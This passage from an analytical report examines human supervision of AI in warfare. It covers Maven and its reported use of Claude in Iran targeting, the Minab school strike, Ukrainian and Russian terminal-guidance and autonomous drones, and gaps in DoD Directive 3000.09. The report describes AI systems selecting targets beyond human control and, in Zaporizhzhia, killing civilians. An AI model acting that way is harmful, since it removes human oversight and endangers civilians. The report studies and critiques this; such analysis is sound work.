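Maven has a broader role than Lavender. It combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images and other surveillance. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer showed how the software identifies a possible target and moves it into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Staff previously moved such detections through eight or nine systems by hand.

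*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a hypothetical example of the rest of the process for this kind of software. An analyst asks for targets in an area and receives a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. The software proposes combinations of aircraft and weapons, and the analyst can ask for others if the target starts to move. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the options.

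At each step, people can reject a target or ask for more evidence, but they choose from what the software shows them, as the battle managers in the DASH trials did. Maven reportedly includes Claude, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, and Lyngaas's sources said Claude sifted intelligence to flag potential targets in Iran.

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency predates the Iran war. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write that about 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also write that Maven made accurate targeting 100 times faster.

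This is a big saving in labour, but the comparison doesn't show whether 20 people would catch as many errors. Much of the work of the other 1,980 may have been tedious copying between systems that could be dropped without harm, but some of it may have involved people checking the same evidence separately and noticing mistakes. If a cell had to prepare 1,000 targets in 24 hours and everyone worked without rest, 2,000 people could spend 48 hours of labour on each target, while 20 people could spend about 29 minutes.

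### The campaign against Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Kahn and colleagues write that the total soon reached thousands, and that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports, from Bloomberg's investigation, that staff used to need hours to prepare target lists and check that each target fitted the operation's aims, and that Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes.

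None of these figures shows how many of the targets were proposed by Maven. Some targets may have been in American databases for years, and the software may only have helped to rank them or match them to weapons.

Secretary Hegseth told the Senate that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. In these statements, neither official said how long people spent on each target or how many targets they rejected.

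### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls differ. Iranian state media counted at least 168 children dead, according to Lyngaas. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from the Iranian agency Mehr News, gives more than 170 dead, most of them schoolgirls. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The Hindustan Times also gives more than 150 in its account of a UN-backed inquiry.

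The Pentagon began an investigation in March but has not published it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the military had also delayed a review of the intelligence. The explanation below therefore comes mainly from officials who described the internal inquiry to Bloomberg.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the military area, and commercial satellite images from the following year show a football field and brightly painted structures. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. The New York Times had earlier found that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show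 the school. These dates are hard to reconcile, because seven-year-old images would be slightly newer than the ones showing the football field.

The officials also blamed the pace of the campaign and cuts to the teams that assess civilian harm. No member of those teams had reviewed the site. The officials said that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

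The available accounts therefore do not establish whether AI helped cause the strike. Officials have alleged that people relied too much on Maven, and the military was using it to prepare the campaign. But The New Indian Express notes that the reporting does not show that an AI system independently chose the school. The accounts also do not show what Maven displayed about the site, or whether a planner without it would have acted differently. The wrong label was in the database before the war, and a planner working by hand might have trusted it too.

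If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission. They took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, although Maven had not been set up to issue one. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added a tool that rechecks the intelligence for inconsistencies and has already found some anomalies. Software could have helped here, since even a simple rule that stops any target whose latest image is several years old would have sent someone to look for a newer one.

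The UN-backed inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That finding concerns legal responsibility for the strike and doesn't establish what part the software played.

### "The approval button alone"

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation quickly enough to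 stop it.

As a remedy, she proposed testing under realistic time pressure, including whether operators can interrupt the system and whether investigators can trace a decision afterwards. Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, told the hearing that some AI systems may be hard to audit after the fact.

One witness focused on the rules that people set before anyone switches the system on, rather than on the operator. He said that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine is working within a framework that humans defined. This fairly describes the reported limits in Gaza. Under such limits, an operator could examine every recommendation carefully and still approve strikes that kill many civilians.

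The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* added little new evidence about how real supervisors behave. Its witnesses were researchers and advocates, with no one from the Pentagon or Palantir, and its record includes +972 Magazine's article on Lavender. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch gave one reason for the lack of evidence, saying that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than governments.

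### Too many lawful targets

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that AI targeting could make war more destructive even if every recommendation were accurate and every reviewer careful. As Shereshevsky explains, the law of war forbids some attacks, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, but it doesn't require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find all the targets. Shany and Shereshevsky call this restraint a principle of the law, and they think AI erodes it by removing the practical limit on finding targets.

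In Shereshevsky's illustration, a team of people finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or about 180 times as many over a year. If the army attacked them all, the harm to civilians per strike would have to fall by more than 99% to keep the total harm the same. The growth reported in Israel was larger. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts had found 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel, and that the system produced 100 a day.

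The hearing opened with an example of this kind of restraint, although it involved no AI. In Iraq in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic on one man's face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison could hold back because he was close enough to see the man's face, which someone working from a list of names can't do.

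Others argue that better information makes each attack less harmful. The IDF told Dwoskin that its tools had made targeting more accurate and minimised harm to civilians. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argued that an army that finds enemy capabilities faster will win sooner, with fewer casualties. B. said he had more trust in a statistical system than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

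Shereshevsky accepts that AI may help armies distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. But civilian deaths can still rise if armies also attack more targets. For example, an army that attacks twice as many targets and kills 40% fewer civilians in each attack kills 20% more civilians overall. RUSI judges that AI could refine targeting but that its use in Gaza was more about speed than accuracy.

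Other factors still limit attacks when targets become easy to find. One officer told +972 Magazine that the army stopped bombing junior suspects mainly to save munitions. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the restraint argument is theoretical. It is unclear whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software or would attack as widely as its analysts could manage.

He and Shany suggest tightening the rule of proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The law could presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or it could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. A fixed number is easier to enforce than a general standard, but it might encourage fighters to hide among more civilians, as Shereshevsky recognises. The second option would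 require a definition of "high-value".

### Why would people who distrust AI approve its targets?

The reports of hasty approval seem to conflict with the experiments on soldiers. Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's study were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI system, and West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice. Both the reports and the experiments could be accurate, because the officers in Gaza were in a very different position from the participants.

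Most importantly, the experiments asked people for their own judgment, while +972 Magazine's sources said the army asked them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. Under such an instruction, an officer's distrust would make little difference. Kahn and colleagues similarly interpret Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept.

Some decision-makers also didn't know that they were dealing with AI. A former official told Dwoskin that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. Without that information, commanders couldn't be more sceptical of the algorithm's recommendations than of those from people.

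Quotas also encourage reviewers to approve targets. Amoroso and colleagues quote an Israeli source who said that staff felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". They add that reviewers may be blamed if they override the system and this goes wrong, but can blame the AI if they approve a bad recommendation. Rejecting a target also takes more work, because the reviewer has to find reasons to doubt a name the system has already supplied.

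Repetition probably mattered too, since B. said officers checked less as the system proved reliable. B. also said the machine's coldness "made it easier" to approve strikes after the attack of 7 October 2023. This is nearly the opposite of algorithm aversion, and no experiment has put participants in a similar situation.

Unlike the experiments, the field reports have no comparison. Perhaps the same officers, under the same orders and in the same mood, would have approved a list from human analysts just as quickly. If so, the haste came from the policy and not from trust in AI. The reports also depend on a small number of anonymous people, who may remember selectively or want to shift the blame. The experiments are limited in a different way, because participants knew that nobody would die.

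The field reports don't show how often reviewers were right. An army could learn more from its own records of how long reviewers kept each file open and how many names they rejected, especially on days when commanders wanted more targets. If a system is wrong one time in ten and its reviewers reject almost nothing, they are missing most of its errors.

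## Drones in Ukraine: operator safety, jamming and lost contact

Ukrainian drone pilots usually work much closer to the fighting than the officers who approved targets in Gaza did, because they have to stay within radio range of their small drones. Russian units hunt for pilots in that area, so Ukraine has an urgent reason to move them farther away, and its war is the best available test of whether autonomy makes that possible. But pilots also need the radio link to stop a drone that is about to hit the wrong target, and Russian jamming often cuts that link.

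### Why Ukraine wants its pilots off the front

In August 2024 Russia's defence ministry set up a drone centre called Rubicon. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), the centre grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, and its units typically attack drone teams and supply routes well behind the front. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. The article doesn't name the brigade or explain whether "losing" includes the wounded. Losses at that rate can't have been typical, because two such weeks in a row would leave a brigade with 9% of its operators. In a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, one battalion commander in Ukraine's 93rd Brigade described losing most of his vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment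 within a week.

The Cipher Brief puts frontline units at 50–60% of their authorised strength, and some at 30%. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, gave official figures of 200,000 soldiers absent without leave and two million men avoiding mobilisation. Evacuating the wounded reportedly takes 24 to 72 hours, whereas military doctors aim for one hour. An American veteran fighting in Ukraine said that a friend lost a leg to a shrapnel wound that should have been easy to treat. This is an anecdote, but long delays would make any wound more dangerous, which strengthens the case for keeping people away from the front.

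Fedorov said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". His near-term goal was to let pilots fly drones from anywhere in the country, and his ultimate goal was full autonomy. These goals have very different consequences for supervision, because flying from farther away requires a better communications link and full autonomy requires none.

### The robot that held a position for 45 days

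The best-known example in Ukraine of fighting from a distance is the Droid TW 12.7, a ground robot with a heavy machine gun. A spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps said one of these robots defended an intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025, with its operator about 10 kilometres away (Washington Technology, *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*, 2026). The Ukrainian military outlet ArmyInform wrote in *Our terminator* (2025) that the defenders lost nobody.

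The claim that the robot "held for 45 days" needs some qualification. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Ground Drone With Machine Gun Defends Frontline Position Solo* says it was "deployed daily", which suggests that it came and went, and The Cipher Brief says such robots needed reloading every 48 hours. Euromaidan Press's *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* reports that the unit's commander had told the same story earlier in an interview with the manufacturer. All these accounts seem to come from the unit, its corps or the company that sells the robot.

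Even if every detail is right, this was a success for remote control, not autonomy, because a person aimed and fired the gun. People also controlled the machines in a December 2024 attack near the village of Lyptsi, where dozens of ground robots and drones assaulted Russian positions without infantry. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, based on dozens of interviews, reports that they were operated by hand from a distance. In both cases, soldiers could stay farther away and still decide when to fire.

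According to a Lowy Institute article, Fedorov said that ground robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in a single month, and the commander of the 3rd Army Corps forecast that units using them could need up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026. Much of the robots' work is delivering supplies, which protects drivers and porters and raises few questions about targeting.

### Terminal guidance, step by step

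Remote control works less well for small attack drones, because many targets have jammers around them. The usual solution is terminal guidance, in which software flies the last part of the attack. CSIS describes how this works with the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system:

1. The pilot flies towards the target area by video. If jamming interrupts the flight, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone is through.
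2. The pilot finds a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock.
3. The software tracks the target and steers towards it. While the link lasts, the pilot can still make small corrections, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.
4. If jamming cuts the link, the drone completes the attack by itself.

A New York Times report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes a two-man crew attacking a building with a drone called Bumblebee. They checked the drone's imagery against a digital map, agreed they had found the target, and handed control to the drone. It lost its signal on the way down and hit an outside wall. Piloted drones had missed the same building. It was unclear whether the attack hurt anyone.

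Supervision therefore ends when the link fails, which may be well after the lock. CSIS reports that portable jammers protect a radius of roughly 200–300 metres. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone covers that distance in 7 to 11 seconds. But the link can fail earlier, and newer software can lock on from much farther away. DroneXL (2026) reports that one manufacturer, NORDA Dynamics, extended its lock-on range from 400 to 2,000 metres and has supplied more than 50,000 modules. At the same speed, a drone that loses contact immediately after locking on flies unsupervised for 14 seconds from 400 metres and 72 seconds from 2,000. A target 2,000 metres away is also smaller on the pilot's screen, and so harder to identify.

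Drones can also lose contact without being jammed. The Hornet, a drone with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose its connection in a steep dive, according to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

After contact is lost, the software can correct for wind or for a truck that turns, but not for a pilot's mistake, such as taking an ambulance for an army truck. If a civilian walks up to the target or a soldier raises his hands to surrender, nobody can call the drone off, whereas a Patriot crew could abort its missile in flight. The tracker might also slip from the chosen vehicle to the one beside it without the pilot knowing.

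### Do the drones hit more often?

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but they are estimates from interviews, and some of the companies sell the technology. The same paper says highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without autonomous navigation, so their improvement would be much smaller, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7.

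On average, hitting a target takes 1 ÷ (success rate) drones, which is about eight at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. These numbers are at least consistent with CSIS's report that forces now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

A strike can count as a "success" without hitting an exact point, because the operators who spoke to CSIS expected the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius". Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 can hit vehicles travelling at up to 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says of AI drones, "They can't hit moving trucks yet".

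None of these rates measures how often the pilot locked on to the right target. Suppose that 5 of every 100 attacks aim at a wrong target. If the hit rate rises from 15% to 75%, the ratio stays at one wrong hit for every 19 right ones, but the average number of wrong hits per 100 attacks rises from 0.75 to 3.75. The ratio would get worse if pilots used to notice some of their mistakes during the final approach, when the target fills the screen.

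### Drones that choose their own targets

With terminal guidance, a person picks the object that the drone attacks, but other drones choose their own targets. The best-documented attack by one of these took place on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the New York Times investigation, reports that operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its software was to choose an exact target, such as a propane tank, on arrival.

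The main evidence comes from the drones used in these attacks, which investigators found had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with a pilot. The computer was not encrypted, so they could read its terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object to attack. These findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Meduza notes that the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the article's photographs were Nvidia products, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

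Better supervision protects civilians only if the supervisor is trying to protect them. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*). The software doesn't seem to have mistaken people for propane tanks. A pilot with a working link might have steered over the building, but would then have flown on towards the target people had already chosen, a petrol station in the middle of a city.

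Fedorov, whom the government had removed by August 2026, told the New York Times that Ukraine had also tested its own fully autonomous system, against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Those tests caused no reported deaths. A Ukrainian manufacturer says that autonomous drones killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years ago, a claim that rests on the company's word. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes this as a one-off test in which ten quadcopters had instructions to destroy everything they encountered.

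It is less clear how often the drones in everyday use choose targets. Meduza reports that both sides have used machine vision at scale only for the last stage of an attack, after a person has chosen the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former pilot and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August that people still play a significant part in every deployed system, especially in choosing targets. But Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) says that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control. DroneXL describes Ukrainian software that guides drones to distant places such as seaports, then identifies and attacks warships, fuel tanks or parked aircraft. If a person picks the port and the type of ship but the software picks the particular ship, whether a person chose the target depends on how "chose" is defined.

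### Several drones per pilot, and less training

If software flies the last stretch, one pilot could in principle handle more drones. The Institute for the Study of War reports a claim by a source in Russia's defence industry that Russian forces had tested a system in combat that lets a pilot switch between several drones while the others cruise. On the Ukrainian side, software called Pasika reportedly lets one person manage dozens (Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*). Neither report gives data on workload or mistakes, and the usual limits on how many drones one person can control presumably apply.

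Having one pilot control several drones could also end supervision earlier than jamming does. A pilot who locks one drone on to a target and turns to the next is no longer watching the first. If the first drone's link still works, the pilot could call it off, but wouldn't know if there was a reason to.

Training time has fallen, at least for the automated functions. CSIS, which spoke to a Ukrainian instructor, reports that soldiers can learn them in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying by hand takes many hours of practice. The Russian source claimed that automation saves one to two months. Ukraine badly needs shorter training because it lets more soldiers use the weapons. But automation shortens only the time needed to learn to fly, not the time needed to learn to tell an enemy vehicle from a friendly or civilian one. If armies give these drones to soldiers after a day's training, the soldiers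 may hit targets accurately but have little practice in choosing them.

CSIS also says that AI reduces operators' cognitive load by ranking threats and recognising targets, including camouflaged ones that a person might miss. It reports no workload measurements and notes that the software in use in early 2025 did only basic recognition and tracking. If the software finds a target that the pilot can barely see, the pilot's confirmation is a weak check on the software.

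### Does jamming make human control impossible?

The argument for removing human control is that drones that need a pilot until impact usually fail to hit their targets, and their pilots may be killed. According to this argument, an enemy whose machines attack without human control will destroy more and lose fewer people, so an army fighting for survival can't keep a person in control without risking defeat. British officials are considering a similar argument about their adversaries.

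Jamming makes it unrealistic to require human control until the moment of impact, but that doesn't mean the machine must choose the target. The 70–80% success rate comes largely from drones that attack what a pilot selected, so most of the advantage is available while a person still makes that choice. The argument for letting the machine choose is stronger when the pilot never sees the target because jamming covers a wide area or hills block the signal. Even then, human control is sometimes possible. CSIS reports that operators of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, flew the final approach mostly by hand against targets more than 1,250 kilometres away. Officials wouldn't explain how the link was maintained.

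Software can also take over navigation without taking over targeting. Cruise control flies a drone through a jammed area, and the pilot takes over again on the other side. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian system that navigates by camera when all radio and satellite signals are lost. A drone with this system could fly home or to a place where the pilot can see again.

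Pilots can also control a drone through a fibre-optic cable that it unwinds behind it. Radio jamming can't interrupt the signal, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia has fitted cables to the Molniya-2, a drone from the same family as the one that struck Zaporizhzhia. This weakens any claim that jamming left Russia no choice, although cables have a limited length and can snag or break. The cable also keeps one end of the system, though not necessarily the pilot, fairly near the front.

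If no link will work, people can still set limits before launch, most simply on area and time. A drone that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes has far fewer chances to meet a civilian than one that searches 100 square kilometres for an hour. Area multiplied by time is 600 times greater for the second drone. A specialist in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* recommends that an operator first guide the drone to the target's area, because an error while it flies 200 kilometres on its own could endanger civilians or friendly troops. An area limit also depends on navigation, since a lost drone can't detect that it has left its area.

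Commanders can also fix the types of target in advance. This works best for objects that are distinctive, military and rarely near civilians. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* reports Ukrainian claims that some drones that lost contact during Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airbases followed a planned route and detonated automatically when they detected their targets. A bomber parked on a military airfield is an especially clear target. Fixing the target type in advance also suits interceptors that attack only incoming drones. The Cipher Brief says Ukraine's Octopus can do this without a person approving each interception, and waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to deaths.

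For people and ordinary vehicles, a list of types is a much weaker safeguard. CSIS describes one Ukrainian targeting kit that can recognise infantry, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. But "infantry" includes wounded and surrendering soldiers, who are protected by the law of war, and a minivan may be carrying ammunition or a family. An opponent can also exploit what the software looks for. In Zaporizhzhia, people have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse targeting software. A list also protects civilians only if it excludes civilian objects, and the Russian list apparently included some.

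A person can authorise a particular attack before launch, with more time and information than a pilot has in the last ten seconds of a flight. A Lyutyi operator told CSIS that he receives a 15- to 20-page plan covering the target, its air defences and the mission minute by minute. That information may be out of date by the time the drone arrives. Fuel tanks will probably still be there after a flight of several hours, but a convoy won't, and a workshop that was empty at night may be full of people by morning.

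Limits set before launch are a form of human control, and they may be enough when the target is a parked bomber. They are not supervision, though, because they can't respond to anything the planners didn't foresee. An army that relies on them has to do its checking when it plans the mission, and should choose targets for which little can change during the flight.

### Does distance improve an operator's judgment?

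Drone pilots probably make fewer mistakes when they are safer. CSIS lists the risk of detection and counterattack among the pressures that make them more likely to err. This evidence again comes from interviews, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same crews' decisions near the front and far from it. Distance doesn't guarantee attention either, as the bored Predator crews showed.

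A drone pilot who moves farther from the front may lose little information. A pilot in a shelter near the front already sees the target only through a camera, and would see the same picture from another city if the link were equally good. More is usually lost when a camera replaces a soldier at the scene. *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the operator of the 45-day robot received targeting data from drones that watched the area continuously. The operator may therefore have seen approaching soldiers sooner than someone in a trench would have.

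The quality of the link and the source of the information matter more. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a drone at 100 km/h flies 55 to 85 metres. The Lyutyi operator said he doesn't know the people who prepare his target analysis, so he can't easily judge how careful they were. Analysts farther back may have too much to look at. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds.

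The strongest reason to expect better judgment from a distant operator is that, unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the operator can wait without being in danger. If the operator of a ground robot waits too long, the army loses a machine that costs $26,000 to $29,000. The operator can therefore hold fire until an approaching figure is clearly a soldier and clearly not surrendering. It is unknown whether operators do this, and commanders who are short of robots may not want them to. Once a drone has locked on and lost contact, its pilot can no longer choose to wait, however safe the pilot is.

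## What the rules ask of the human supervisor

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under this policy, a drone that finishes its attack after losing contact with its pilot is not an autonomous weapon, as long as a person picked the target.

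The directive's rule is mainly about design. A weapon can satisfy it even if its operator approves everything without looking, as long as the design gave the operator a chance to exercise judgment. Because the rule covers commanders as well as operators, the judgment can also come hours before an attack, from a commander who will never see the target. The directive doesn't define "appropriate".

The US directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive never uses the phrase "human in the loop", and it allows weapons that select and engage targets by themselves if senior officials approve the weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*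 had already corrected the same misunderstanding about the 2012 version.

### From design to fielding

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator.

The directive requires a display that shows trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, gives feedback on the system's status, and makes it clear how to switch functions on and off. Such a display might have helped the Patriot officer who lost track of his batteries' mode, but it would have been less help to the crew of the Vincennes, who were mistaken about the aircraft. The directive also calls for data sources that staff can audit, but it doesn't require the display to show target data that the machine has not already interpreted.

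Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. After the first operational tests, any change to the system requires further tests to show that critical safety features still work. The Department of Defense defines "failure" to include human error, jamming and poor interaction between people and machines, so a supervisor's mistake counts as a failure of the system. The services must minimise such failures, which means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", though the directive gives no figure for these.

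The services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment, and must review the training periodically so that people understand what the autonomy can and can't do. This addresses Hawley's complaint about rote drills, but the directive doesn't specify how long the training must last or how well operators must catch the machine's errors to pass.

Three senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. At the second review, they must verify that tests have shown the displays, doctrine and training allow appropriate human judgment. This requirement is the closest the directive comes to testing the supervisor. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

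Outsiders can't tell how strict these reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and few waivers, and pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists a provision that would require the Secretary of Defense to notify congressional defence committees of a waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

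### No minimum time and no maximum number

The table compares the directive with the four conditions of effective supervision.

| Condition | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Engagements that end within the intended period | How long a person must have to review or veto one |
| Information | An understandable display and auditable data sources | Whether the supervisor has independent evidence about the target |
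| Attention | Trained operators | Length of shifts, number of systems per person, and any measure of attention |
| Authority | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Whether the operator must keep contact until impact |

It makes sense that the directive sets no minimum review time, because no single figure would suit both a missile crew that may have a minute and a planning staff that may have a week. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the drafters wanted a text that could adapt to new technology.

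The Pentagon could set a standard method and let each programme work out its own numbers. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds in tests to check an engagement and has one minute to veto it. That operator can check three engagements that begin together. If the weapon can begin ten at once, the programme needs four operators or a lower limit on simultaneous engagements. It could measure attention by planting errors in the last hour of a shift and counting how many the operator catches.

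The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the performance of autonomy. It has no equivalent threshold for the person who is supposed to notice when the autonomy fails.

### Lighter review for defensive weapons

The most important exemption from the senior review covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or very heavy attacks. These weapons may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. Automatic missile defence such as Patriot's fits this description. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for design, testing and training.

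The case for the exemption is that defenders under missile attack need automation, and that the target is usually another machine. But the exemption depends on what the weapon is *intended* to attack, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado intended to hit a missile.

The definition of a supervised weapon has a similar weakness. It requires only that the design let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Patriot's controls gave both crews a way to stop the missile, and neither crew used it. A review of whether crews actually intervene in time would be most useful for these very fast weapons, but they are the ones that the rules can exempt from review.

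Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The Department of Defense doesn't limit this exemption to sudden or very heavy attacks. This is harder to justify, because nobody aboard will die if the operator waits too long. The general requirement for appropriate human judgment remains, but a force could in principle face less high-level scrutiny when fielding an autonomous weapon to protect a drone boat than when fielding one to attack.

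The 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of these decisions. Experts told Breaking Defense that the rewrite clarified the process without imposing major new limits on development.

### Who selected the target?

A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but all tanks of a given model are not. By this definition, a drone that flies to a port to attack one flotilla is semi-autonomous, while a drone that attacks any warship of a certain type there is autonomous.

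The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that find the target after launch. For these missiles, the directive relies on tactics, such as where and when to fire, to maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets. The operator may therefore judge well at launch but be unable to affect what happens a minute later.

Decision-support software is mostly outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons. The directive covers functions that suggest or rank targets when they are part of a weapon system, but generally not a separate program that produces a target list. An officer approving hundreds of targets from such a list is therefore not entitled under the directive to the clear display and certified training it requires for the operator of a single missile. Other rules still apply to that officer, including the law of war and the Pentagon's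 principles for AI.

In the summer of 2026 this gap became part of a dispute over definitions. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does rather than what it is made of. If software fuses the sensor data, picks the target and orders a drone to strike, then in their view the software has selected and engaged the target, using the drone as its instrument. They would therefore count any such "agent" as an autonomous weapon, whether it sits in a munition or commands one. Noah Tan, writing in Just Security in July, agreed that the Pentagon needs to update its terms but opposed an overhaul.

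Bondar and Mande make the stronger argument about fully automatic chains, since it would be odd to review the drone and ignore the program that decides whom it attacks. Their wider statement that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill" is too broad, because it could cover software that only schedules fuel deliveries. Their formal definition would still leave out programs that produce target lists for an officer to approve, because these don't engage targets "without further intervention", even if the officer approves each target in seconds. To cover those programs, the Pentagon would have to set standards for the review of recommendations, whatever it calls the software.

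CSIS wants the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now and eventually move operators from in the loop to on the loop.

### Has the directive changed?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and required a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

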